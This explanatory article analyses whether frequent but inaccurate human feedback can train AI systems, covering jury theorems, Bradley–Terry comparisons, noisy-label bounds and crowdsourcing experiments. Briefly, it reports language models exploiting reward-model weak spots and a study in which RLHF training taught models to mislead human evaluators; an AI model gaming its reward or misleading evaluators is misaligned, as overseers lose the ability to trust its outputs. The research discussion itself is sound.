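# Learning from frequent but inaccurate human feedback

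## The claim and what it assumes

In learning from human feedback, a family of methods for training AI systems, people judge what a system does and training shifts it towards the behaviour they approve of. Engineers first used these methods mostly for simulated robots and video games. Since about 2022 they have also used them to train the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People make mistakes when they judge, but a common view is that this matters little as long as the judgments are frequent, because the mistakes average out.

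Suppose a robot arm is learning to sort 200 kinds of object into two bins. One person labels every move "good" or "bad" and is right 60% of the time. An expert is right 99% of the time but labels only one move in a hundred. Which person teaches the robot better?

After 1,000 moves, five for each kind of object, the first person has given about 600 correct marks and 400 wrong ones. If the robot goes by the majority of the five marks for each kind, and the mistakes fall at random, it will sort about 137 of the 200 kinds correctly. The expert's ten comments settle ten kinds at most, and guesswork on the other 190 brings the total to about 105. After 10,000 moves the frequent rater has brought the robot to roughly 185 kinds, and the expert to about 150, even if no two comments went to the same kind. (With only one kind of object to learn, the two would be nearly level after 100 moves: the expert's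 single comment is right 99% of the time, and the majority of 100 marks about 98%.)

So the frequent, inaccurate rater is better here. But suppose the rater had misread the instructions for 80 of the kinds, so that every mark was wrong for those and right for the other 120. The accuracy would still be 60%, but the robot would sort only 120 kinds correctly, whether after 1,000 moves or a million.

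Some real feedback channels are right only about 60% of the time. *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (2019) trained simulated robots on feedback that was 55%, 60% or 70% accurate, and chose 60% to match the typical accuracy of software that detects a watching person's reaction from brain recordings.

### How a system learns from judgments

Most of this work builds on reinforcement learning, which *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis, 2022) describes as learning by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward after each action, and looks for the behaviour that earns the largest total reward. The rule that picks an action in each situation is called the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that has to keep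 a room at 70°F by turning a heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random, but over many rounds it arrives at a sensible policy, such as turning the heater on below 70°F and off above it.

The reward for a thermostat is easy to write down, but nobody has managed to write one down for a helpful answer or a tidy kitchen. For tasks like these, people judge what the system did, and their judgments take the place of the missing formula. Here, a *rater* is a person who judges, and the *learner* is the system in training.

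The simplest judgment is a mark of right or wrong, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down. Training can treat a mark as a reward, say +1 or −1, or count it as a vote on whether the action was the best one in that situation. In *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2020), a robot learned which action belonged to which hand gesture. The feedback came from the rater's brain activity, recorded with an electrode cap. Software searched the recording for an error-related potential, a response the brain produces when a person notices a mistake. The robot received a reward of −0.25 if the software found one and 1 if it did not.

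Raters of language models usually see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset in which the question was who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. The method exists mainly because people find such a choice much easier than writing an ideal answer.

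A comparison says which answer is better but gives no reward. To get from one to the other, most developers assume that every answer A has a hidden score r(A), and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. When two answers have equal scores, each is equally likely to be chosen. A gap of 0.4 gives the better answer 60% of the votes, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The model therefore includes votes for the worse answer, which are most common when the two answers are close in quality. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these percentages, so the votes can only be used to estimate the answers' relative scores.

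Liu and colleagues describe three stages of training a language model on such comparisons. First, the model learns to imitate answers that people have written. Next, developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to score each answer, adjusting the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Finally, reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started, because a model that strays can exploit the reward model's weak spots.

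It is easy to overcount the feedback a learner has had by including the reward model's scores. The model can score millions of answers in the raters' place, but those scores contain no more information about what people want than the human labels it was trained on. If it learned from those labels to overrate long answers, it will overrate them every time. The argument that frequent feedback makes up for inaccurate feedback therefore depends on how often people give judgments, not how often the model scores answers.

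### Accuracy, frequency and the two ways of being wrong

*Accuracy*, written p, is the probability that a single judgment is right. *Frequency* can mean either the probability that a given action receives a judgment or the total number of judgments collected.

A rater can make two kinds of error. Approving bad behaviour is a *false positive*, and rejecting good behaviour is a *false negative*. Work on brain signals often swaps these terms. Kim and colleagues treat a detected error as the "positive" event, so their false positive is a good action that the robot takes for a bad one. A single accuracy figure does not show how often a rater makes each kind of error. If 90% of a robot's moves are good, a rater who presses "good" every time without looking is right 90% of the time and teaches the robot nothing. "Better than chance" must therefore mean that the rater is more likely to approve good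 behaviour than bad, which an accuracy above 50% does not guarantee.

All of this assumes that a right judgment exists. Often one does, as when the block either belongs in the left bin or doesn't, but sometimes experts disagree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.087 when experts rated how well AI responses handled boundaries. This measure of agreement is 1 when raters agree perfectly and around 0 when ratings depend largely on the rater and almost not at all on the response. Experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Averaging such ratings produces a label that matches no expert's view. More ratings would make the average more stable, but it has no clear meaning to call that average more correct unless the developers want to measure average opinion.

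### The argument, premise by premise

The general claim is that if a learner's behaviour is judged often enough, it matters little that many of the judgments are wrong. *Policy Shaping*, a 2013 paper by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, makes the strongest version of this claim. It studies feedback that marks behaviour right or wrong, and holds that, given enough time, any such feedback should suffice if its accuracy differs from chance. Lambert offers practitioners a milder rule of thumb, that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and gives a very reliable signal after careful filtering.

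Noise and bias are the two terms on which everything turns. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, keep them apart as two separate qualities of feedback. Noise is variation between judgments of the same thing, and their remedy for extra noise is a larger number of samples. Bias is error that leans the same way each time. For that they recommend measuring the lean against cases with known answers and correcting for it, or mixing in other kinds of feedback. The claim is about noise, and it needs several assumptions to keep bias out. Written as an argument, it has six premises:

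1. *Each judgment is better than chance.* If judgments are no better than chance, more of them add nothing; if they are worse, more of them push the learner towards the wrong answer.
2. *Errors are independent, so that one mistake makes no other mistake more likely.* If raters err together, a hundred judgments may carry only as much information as five.
3. *The learner pools judgments that bear on the same question.* If it does not, each decision rests on a single judgment and is wrong as often as the rater is.
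4. *Errors do not cluster on a recognisable kind of question or answer.* If they do, the learner picks up the mistake as though it were part of the task.
5. *The learner's own behaviour does not bring the errors about.* If it does, accuracy falls as training goes on.
6. *Enough judgments are affordable.* If they are not, the money or the raters' patience runs out before the errors have cancelled.

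From these it follows that the learner ends up with nearly the same policy that accurate feedback would have taught it.

Averaging needs only judgments that are better than chance, independent and pooled. Under these conditions, the right answer to any one question gains a larger lead as judgments accumulate. The premise about clusters is needed because accuracy is an average over questions. A rater who is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 30% of the time on equally many hard ones is 60% accurate overall, but more judgments from this rater will make the learner more confident in the right answers to the easy questions and the wrong answers to the hard ones.

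Clustered errors are easy to confuse with errors that raters share, and an error can be both. If five raters check a date against the same faulty web page, they will all make the same mistake, but a sixth rater with a better source could expose it. A preference for long or expert-sounding answers, one of the biases that Metz and colleagues list, affects every question on which a long answer competes with a short one, and a new rater probably has it too.

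Premise 5 is needed because raters can become less accurate as the model trains, and no measurement made before training can rule this out. A developer may find that raters are 80% accurate on the current model's answers and plan the number of labels accordingly. Training then shifts the answers towards whatever the raters approve, including what they approve by mistake. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared the same evaluators' error rates on a model's output before and after this kind of training. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators in one question-answering setup, 76% in another and 90% in programming. In the question-answering setups, evaluators used the full three minutes both times, so they had not become careless.

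*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats mistakes from limited time, attention or care as a tractable problem that better working conditions and quality checks can reduce but never eliminate. It classes the tradeoff between the cost and quality of feedback as fundamental. This roughly fits the claim, which implies that learning can tolerate careless mistakes but that the cost of feedback remains a problem.

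### Why so many people would like it to be true

Accurate judgment is expensive. Lambert estimates that a single human preference label in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and calls a contract of about $500,000 small. Specialised tasks such as programming need raters with specialised knowledge, who are scarce. A label from an AI model costs less than a cent, but by the same rule of thumb AI labels are "low-noise and high-bias", so averaging them removes little of their error.

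Rough human judgment is plentiful. People who use a chatbot constantly click, copy, skip and rephrase. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that users must stop what they are doing to give ratings and comparisons, while logs record their ordinary use at almost no cost. Brain signals have a similar appeal in robotics because the error response takes no effort from the person watching. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a simulated learner improved faster with feedback decoded from brain recordings than with a sparse reward alone. This was true for nearly all of the twelve people recorded, including some whose signals the software decoded with only moderate accuracy.

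If the claim holds, a developer can make up for less accurate labels by collecting more of them, and the practical question is how many more. *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning* (2020) allowed 1,000 labels when simulated feedback was right 60% of the time. At 70%, it allowed less than half as many: 450 for a navigation task and 300 for a reaching task. The extra labels needed at lower accuracy would be a large expense at ten dollars each, but a trivial one if they came from existing logs.

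The most plentiful kinds of feedback are also the ones whose errors look least random. Wang and colleagues note that users often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything from an open-ended chat, however much they liked it. A developer who treats every uncopied response as bad will therefore collect many false negatives, mostly from open-ended chats. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a production chat system, rejects thumbs-up data as a direct training target because of biases like these. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched two large collections of real conversations for feedback that users gave in passing, and tested whether a model could learn from what users said as well as from whether they were pleased. Using the content of the feedback helped on short questions designed by researchers, but not on longer, more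 complex ones.

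## Many judgments on one question: how independent errors cancel

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published a theorem about voting that makes precise the idea that errors average out. In the modern version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a group chooses between two answers, one of them correct, by majority vote. Each member has the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and members make their mistakes independently. The chance that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

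For a learner, the "members" are the judgments on one question, such as all the marks a robot has received for dropping a mug into the left bin. The mathematics is the same whether a hundred people give one mark each or one person gives a hundred, provided that each error is independent of the others.

### Why the majority improves

To see why a larger group does better, take an odd number of judgments and add two. The new pair can change the outcome only if the majority had a lead of one. Either the right answer led by one and both new judgments are wrong, or the wrong answer led by one and both are right. Write q for 1 − p, and suppose there were 2k + 1 judgments to begin with. The probabilities are:

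The pair spoils a right majority: C × p^(k+1) × q^k × q²

The pair repairs a wrong majority: C × p^k × q^(k+1) × p²

C, the number of orders in which such votes can arrive, is the same in both lines, so the extra pair is p/q times as likely to repair a wrong majority as to spoil a right one. When judgments are right 60% of the time, the pair repairs three wrong majorities for every two right ones it spoils.

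The chance that the majority is right also approaches 1, because the right answer's lead in votes grows faster than the random variation in that lead. If each judgment is right with probability p, it adds 2p − 1 to the lead on average, so after n judgments the average lead is proportional to n, while its standard deviation is proportional to √n. At 60% accuracy, the average lead after 100 judgments is 20, with a standard deviation of about 10. After 10,000 judgments it is 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 100. Chance could plausibly erase a lead of two standard deviations, but not one of 20.

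The exact chance that a majority of n judgments is right is a sum over all the ways in which more than half of them can be right:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judgments out of n. With three judgments at 60%, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, which makes 0.648 in total. The same sum gives the other entries in this table:

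| Accuracy of one judgment | 1 judgment | 3 judgments | 11 judgments | 101 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The first few extra judgments improve accuracy only a little. If each judgment is right 60% of the time, taking the majority of three instead of relying on one adds less than five percentage points, and the majority of five is right 68% of the time. This is why the robot in the opening example sorted only about 137 of its 200 kinds of object correctly after five marks for each. If each judgment is right 55% of the time, even the majority of 101 is wrong about one time in six.

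At 40%, the majority in the table becomes less accurate as judgments are added, because the wrong answer is now ahead and its lead grows. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found this pattern in an AI model that checked coding work against a list of requirements. The researchers asked the model about each requirement nine times. On about a fifth of the requirements, the model was usually wrong. A single answer was right 10.5% of the time, a majority of three 6.5%, and a majority of seven 2.4%. Part of this decline comes from the method, because the researchers used the same nine answers to identify these requirements. On the rest, voting brought accuracy close to 100%.

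A rater who is wrong more often than right is still informative if the learner knows it. Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, point out that the mathematics is symmetric around one half, so a learner can reverse the judgments of a rater who is right 40% of the time and treat them as 60% accurate. This fits the wording of the claim in *Policy Shaping*, which requires only that accuracy differ from chance. But the learner has to find out whether the rater's accuracy is above or below one half. If all the raters are equally bad, it cannot tell from the votes alone, and someone has to check their judgments on a few questions with known answers.

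Once the votes are counted, the learner can use the majority's margin to estimate the chance that it is right, which is better than using the average success rate for groups of that size. If each vote is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, a majority that leads by m votes is right with probability 1 / (1 + (q/p)^m), regardless of the total number of votes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives an example with fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time. The chance that the group is right is about 94% before the vote, but only 84.5% after an 8–6 split. By the same formula, a 51–50 majority of judgments that are each right 60% of the time is no more reliable than a single one of those judgments.

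The formula assumes that both answers are equally likely beforehand. MacKay (2003), a textbook on information theory, shows that majority voting is the best possible rule under that condition, because each judgment multiplies the odds on its answer by p/q. If one answer is more likely beforehand, a bare majority against it may not be enough. Suppose that 90% of a robot's moves are good, so the odds that any given move is good are 9 to 1. A "bad" mark that is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds against the move by 1.5, so the "bad" marks must outnumber the "good" marks by six before the move is more likely bad than good.

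All these figures assume that voters' errors are independent, but real voters' errors are often not fully independent. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three versions of an AI classifier were 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% accurate, and their majority vote was 87.7% accurate. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been about 94% accurate.

### What one accurate judgment is worth

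To compare a few good judgments with many poor ones, we need to know how fast the majority's error shrinks. A short count gives the answer. There are 2^n possible sequences of right and wrong judgments. If at least half the judgments in a sequence are wrong, the probability of that sequence is at most (p(1 − p))^(n/2), the probability of an even split. Multiplying the two gives a ceiling on the chance of a wrong majority:

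P(majority wrong) ≤ (2√(p(1 − p)))^n = exp(−n × d), where d = −ln(2√(p(1 − p)))

So d measures how much each judgment contributes to driving the error down. Gao and colleagues proved that, for equally accurate raters and large n, the error really does fall at this rate and that no cleverer way of combining the judgments can make it fall faster. Dividing one d by another therefore gives an exchange rate between accuracy and number:

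| Accuracy | d | Judgments worth one at 90% | Judgments for a majority that is right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.511 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 2.3 | 13 |
| 0.60 | 0.0204 | 25 | about 130 |
| 0.55 | 0.0050 | 102 | about 540 |
| 0.51 | 0.0002 | about 2,550 | about 13,500 |

The ratio of 25 judgments at 60% accuracy to one at 90% is exact only for large numbers of judgments. A majority vote needs 41 judgments at 60% to match a single judgment at 90%, and about 28 for each judgment to match five. The ratio keeps falling towards 25 as the required certainty rises.

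By this measure, one comment from the 99% accurate expert in the opening example is worth 79 judgments that are 60% accurate. The frequent rater gives 100 judgments for each of the expert's comments, which is why the two did nearly equally well when the robot had only one kind of object to learn.

Many judgments are needed when each rater's accuracy is close to one half. Suppose one rater who is correct 90% of the time says "left", and several who are correct 60% of the time say "right". The first judgment multiplies the odds of "left" by 9, and each of the others multiplies the odds of "right" by 1.5, so six of them are enough to outweigh it if they all agree. But such raters rarely all agree. They split about 60–40, so each judgment adds only 0.2 to the majority's lead on average, and a lead of five or six takes between 25 and 30 judgments.

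At 55%, each vote of the lead multiplies the odds by only 1.22. The lead now has to be about eleven, and it grows by 0.1 per judgment, so it takes about 110 judgments. Halving the edge over chance has doubled the required lead and halved the rate at which it grows, so four times as many judgments are needed. Close to one half, d is approximately 2(p − ½)². *Odds Law* (2026), a paper on solving hard problems reliably, uses the corresponding bound on the error, exp(−2n(p − ½)²). As p approaches one half, the squared edge goes to zero and the number of judgments needed grows without limit.

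This makes small differences in accuracy very important when raters are barely better than chance. Raising accuracy from 55% to 60% has the same effect as quadrupling the number of judgments, whereas raising it from 90% to 95% has the same effect as adding only about 60% more. Planning is also risky, because a developer who believes that raters are 60% accurate when they are 55% accurate will order about a quarter of the judgments needed and won't be able to detect the shortfall from the size of the dataset.

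### Information per judgment

We can also value a judgment by how much information it contains. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, worked out how to measure this for noisy communication lines in 1948. In one example from *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, a line transmits 1,000 binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. The line carries 919 bits of information a second, not the 990 left after subtracting the errors, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. If the line is pure noise, half the digits are still right by chance, so subtraction would give 500 bits a second. But the line then carries no information, because the receiver would do just as well to flip a coin.

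A judgment between two equally likely answers is like one digit on such a line. If it is right with probability p, it contains

1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) is the uncertainty that remains after the judgment. It is 0 for a perfect rater and 1 for a coin flip. A judgment that is 90% likely to be correct contains 0.53 bits of information, one at 80% contains 0.28, one at 60% contains 0.029 and one at 55% contains 0.007. A thousand marks at 60% include about 600 correct ones but contain at most 29 bits, as much information as 29 yes-or-no answers known to be correct. Ten comments from the 99% expert contain about 9 bits.

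Measured in bits, one judgment at 90% accuracy is worth 18 at 60% or 73 at 55%, somewhat less than the 25 and 102 that d gives. Near 50% accuracy, both measures shrink with the square of the edge over chance. They differ because the number of bits is an upper limit on what any scheme could extract from the judgments, while d describes what happens when raters judge the same question repeatedly.

Repeating each bit and taking a majority vote is a wasteful way to correct errors. MacKay imagines a disk drive that flips one bit in ten, which would need about 60 copies of each bit to get the error rate down to one in 10^15. At 60% accuracy, it would need more than 1,500. Shannon proved that a sender with a suitable code for long messages can make errors as rare as desired without sending ever more digits per bit of message. The minimum is about two digits per bit at 90% accuracy and about 34 at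 60%.

Efficient error-correcting codes mix many message bits into each check digit. Raters cannot do this because they only answer the questions they are given. But the right answers to different questions are often related, which also provides redundancy. Shannon observed that a reader can use context to reconstruct an English text even when a sizable fraction of the letters are wrong. A learner that finds a similar pattern across questions may need far fewer judgments on each one than the majority-vote figures suggest.

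### Two studies from 2008

In the mid-2000s Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for a few cents each. This let researchers buy many labels from non-experts, and in 2008 two papers examined how well many cheap labels could replace a few good ones.

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, simulated labellers on twelve datasets with two possible labels per example, such as mushrooms sorted into two classes. They replaced the true labels with ones that were right with a fixed probability, trained a decision tree (a model that classifies by a series of simple tests) on these noisy labels, and tested it on examples with true labels. In one setup, labels were right 60% of the time and each new example cost as much as three labels. Using the majority of five labels per example then gave a better model than using one label per example on eleven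 of the datasets and tied on the twelfth.

They also tried adding extra labels where these would help most, starting from three labels per example at 60% accuracy. Relabeling the examples with the most mixed votes did worse in the long run than spreading the extra labels evenly. By the formula for the lead, a majority of 600 to 400 is almost certainly right even though the votes are very mixed, while a unanimous 3 to 0 is wrong 23% of the time. The mixed-vote plan kept adding labels to examples that were already settled and never went back to the unanimous mistakes.

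A better plan estimated the chance that each majority was wrong and combined this with the trained model's uncertainty. Average accuracy across the twelve datasets was 79.5% with this plan and 73.7% with an even spread of labels. Because a computer generated the errors, they were independent and no example was harder to label than any other. The experiments therefore show what learners gain when the theorem's conditions hold, but Sheng and colleagues expected real labellers to make correlated errors.

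Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $25.82 for 21,690 labels, ten per item on five language tasks. In one task, workers rated 100 news headlines on scales for six emotions and for how positive or negative the headline was. Six experts had already rated the same headlines. Snow and colleagues averaged the ratings of two workers, then three, and so on up to ten, to find how many workers were needed for the average to agree with the experts as well as one expert agreed with the others.

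On average, it took four workers to match a single expert. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while joy took seven and surprise nine. For fear, even ten workers did not match the expert, with a correlation of 0.689 against the expert's 0.711.

Four workers to one expert is a low ratio. In the majority-vote formula, it corresponds to replacing an expert who is right 90% of the time with raters who are right about 74% of the time. The comparison is rough, since the workers gave numerical ratings and were judged by their agreement with other experts, but it suggests that they were much better than raters who are right 60% of the time, for whom the ratio is 25 to one. The study gives no reason to expect that so few raters would be enough if their feedback were barely better than chance.

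Snow and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict the emotions in new headlines. When the program was trained on one expert's ratings, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.12 with the other experts' ratings. The correlation was 0.14 when it was trained on one worker rating per headline, and 0.19 when it was trained on ten. They suggest that a single expert has consistent leanings, whereas even a set with one worker rating per headline comes from several people, whose leanings partly cancel. However, all three correlations are low, and the program learned from only 100 headlines.

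Snow and colleagues took the majority vote of ten workers on tasks with a fixed choice of answers. The majority was right 89.7% of the time about whether one sentence followed from another, where experts agreed with each other 91% to 96% of the time, and 94% of the time about which of two events came first. Because workers differed in skill, the researchers also tried weighting each worker's votes by past performance on questions with expert answers. This raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 on the event task.

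The last task was to pick the right meaning of "president" in 177 passages. The majority disagreed with the expert label only once, when the label wrongly classed the Egyptian president as the head of a company. Nine of the ten workers voted against that label.

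## One judgment each on many questions: how a model pools noisy labels

Snow and colleagues could correct an expert's mistake about the Egyptian president because ten workers had judged the same passage. In feedback on language models, usually only one rater compares a given pair of answers, so there is no other judgment to correct that rater's mistake.

Even when each question gets only one label, a trained model can average out mistakes, because it computes all its judgments from one shared set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and each label changes them slightly. Suppose a hurried rater prefers an answer that cites an invented source. That label pushes the model towards invented sources, but if raters rejected invented sources in most of the other comparisons where one came up, those labels together push it more strongly the other way.

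### Voting on a rule instead of a case

Suppose a robot has to decide which machine parts to keep. Every part goes through 20 pass-or-fail checks, and the right decision depends only on how many it passes. The checks can come out in 1,048,576 ways, so few combinations will be judged more than once. But there are only 21 totals, from 0 to 20. A learner designed to use only the total can group the parts by total and take the majority label in each group.

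*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) uses rules of this type as an example. Taking the majority label in each group gives the same result as choosing, from all possible rules, the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. The second method also works for problems with no obvious groups. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird analysed it in 1988, assuming that each label is independently wrong with the same probability η = 1 − p.

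A rule disagrees with a label if the label is right and the rule is wrong, or the other way round. Adding the two probabilities gives:

share of labels the rule disagrees with = η + (1 − 2η) × the rule's true error rate

If 40% of the labels are wrong, a perfect rule disagrees with 40% of them, a rule that is wrong 10% of the time disagrees with 42%, and a coin flip disagrees with 50%. The rules stay in the right order, but the differences between them are a fifth as large as they would be with correct labels. Chance variation in a measured disagreement rate falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a difference a fifth as large takes 25 times as many labels. If a fraction η of the labels is wrong, the number needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)².

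Angluin and Laird's theorem turns this into a count. If the right rule is one of N candidates, then

2 × ln(2N/δ) / (ε² × (1 − 2η)²)

labels are enough for the rule with the fewest disagreements to have a true error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The robot has 2^21 candidate rules, because each of the 21 totals can mean "keep" or "reject". To get a rule that is wrong on fewer than 10% of parts, with 95% probability, it needs these numbers of labels:

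| Share of labels that are wrong | Factor 1/(1 − 2η)² | Labels that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 3,600 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 5,700 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 10,100 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 22,800 |
| 40% | 25 | 91,200 |
| 45% | 100 | 365,000 |

The 91,200 labels are enough only because the learner knows that combinations of check results with the same total can be treated alike. Even if each label went to a different combination, the labels would cover less than a tenth of the million combinations. Without knowing that only the total matters, the learner would have to consider every way of sorting the combinations, and by the formula it would need about 3.6 billion labels.

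These counts are upper bounds, and Diochnos reports that Laird later proved a smaller one, which grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². But no learner can avoid the factor of 1/(1 − 2η)² for wrong labels. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves this even for a learner that receives its examples in quantum form. Since 1 − 2η equals 2p − 1, or twice the edge over chance, the number of labels needed when pooling across cases grows with the inverse square of that edge, as it does for repeated votes on one question.

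The same method can estimate the raters' error rate, η, without an answer key, because the best rule disagrees with a share of the labels close to η. This works only if raters are right more often than not and the correct rule is among the candidates. If the correct rule is missing, the best rule's own mistakes will look like rater errors.

The errors do not have to be entirely random. Diochnos shows that the same number of labels is enough if a random share η of them is exposed to an adversary, who chooses which of those to flip. An adversary who can also replace the question is much more dangerous. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that if such an adversary controls one example in eleven, no learner can guarantee an error rate below 10%.

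### Digit classifiers trained on mostly wrong labels

Angluin and Laird's learner compares every candidate rule, which is impossible for a neural network with millions of parameters. Training instead adjusts the network to agree more closely with one batch of labels after another, and if most of the labels are wrong, these adjustments could plausibly make the network useless.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). For each correctly labelled image in the training set, they added a fixed number of images with random labels. Their most extreme test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 100 random labels for each correct one. Because a random label is right one time in ten, about 11 labels in 101 were right, compared with 10.1 if all the labels had been random. A convolutional network, a standard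 design for images, still recognised 91% of the digits in a correctly labelled test set, while a perceptron, a much simpler model, recognised about 40%.

Networks tolerated less noise on harder tasks. With ten random labels per correct one, a larger network correctly classified more than 85% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection. ImageNet has many more categories, and the highest ratio tested there was five random labels per correct one. At that ratio, the right category was among the network's top five guesses more than 70% of the time.

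In most of these experiments, each image appeared once with its correct label and many times with random ones, which looks more like repeated votes on one case than single votes on many cases. Rolnick and colleagues therefore ran a check with 2,500 correctly labelled digits and gave the random labels to other images. The results were essentially the same, so the network was pooling labels across different images.

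The right label has to remain the most common one for each kind of image. To find out how firm this condition is, the researchers used 20 noisy labels per correct one and made one particular wrong digit more and more common among them. Accuracy stayed close to its level with evenly spread errors until the favourite wrong digit was almost as common as the right one, and then it fell. (Whether this is reassuring about biased raters is disputed.)

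The condition is easy to meet with ten categories, because the wrong labels are spread over nine of them and the right label can be the most common with only 11% of the total. With only two options, such as thumbs up and thumbs down, 100 random labels per correct one would make the labels 50.5% accurate. We therefore can't infer much from the 100 to 1 ratio about how inaccurate a rater of good and bad behaviour can be.

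The amount of data needed grew about as fast as the theory predicts. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, the network needed 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were fifty. The total number of labels, including the random ones, therefore rose from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23. The edge over chance was about 4.6 times smaller with fifty random labels than with ten, so the theory predicts an increase by a factor of about 4.6 squared, or 21.

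Rolnick and colleagues explain the result by what happens within a batch. Random labels pull the parameters in different directions and roughly cancel out, while the slight surplus of correct labels pulls them consistently in one direction. Larger batches made their networks more robust to label noise, as this explanation predicts. When they simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy no longer fell as they added noise.

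### Memorised errors

A large enough network can also memorise its training labels, including the wrong ones. Its output for a memorised case then depends on a single judgment instead of pooling many. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which networks learned general patterns first and fitted individual errors later. This suggests stopping training early or going through the data only once.

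Memorising is not always harmful. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, 2022) reports that certain networks, including ones with more parameters than they need, tolerate evenly spread errors up to the theoretical limit without any countermeasure. But Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, found that ordinary training did badly after they flipped 20% of the labels in a dataset of rated answers. They trained small networks to predict the ratings, with up to 600 passes through the data. The ordinary network explained 9% of the variation in unflipped test labels, while a network that left out labels that clashed with those of similar answers explained 31%.

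### Comparisons and near-ties

Under the Bradley–Terry model, votes for the worse answer are useful because their share shows how far apart the two answers' hidden scores are. If raters always chose the better answer, their votes would show only which answer was better.

A single vote on a pair cannot show how divided raters would be, but votes on many similar pairs can. If answers that cite a source beat otherwise similar answers 60% of the time, the model will learn to score answers with a source about 0.4 points higher, even if no two raters saw the same pair.

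Under Bradley–Terry, wrong votes are most common when the two items in a pair have close scores, which is also when choosing the wrong one loses the least. Suppose a developer relies on one vote per pair. With a gap of 0.4 points, the vote is wrong 40% of the time, but each mistake loses only 0.4 points, so the average loss is 0.16. With a gap of 3, each mistake loses 3 points, but only about 5% of votes are wrong, so the average loss is about 0.14. The average loss is highest, at 0.28, when the gap is about 1.3. If a careless rater is instead wrong on 20% of pairs regardless of the gap, the average loss at a gap of 3 is 0.6 points.

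Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, found a related pattern in trained language models. One of their methods, which gave every comparison equal weight, predicted held-out comparisons most accurately, beating the nearest standard method by about eight percentage points. Another, which gave more weight to clear preferences, predicted fewer comparisons correctly, but the resulting model wrote better answers. They argue that this happens because a model can become more accurate on close pairs while becoming less accurate on clear ones, which matter more for the quality of its writing.

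Bradley–Terry does not allow for plain carelessness. With a gap of 10, it expects one wrong vote in 22,000, so a single slip on an obvious pair can distort the scores badly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues dealt with this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots from people's choices between short video clips. They assumed that the rater answered at random 10% of the time. This leaves a 5% chance of a wrong vote on even the most obvious pair, so one slip has less influence. (Later methods correct for a known error rate in more elaborate ways.)

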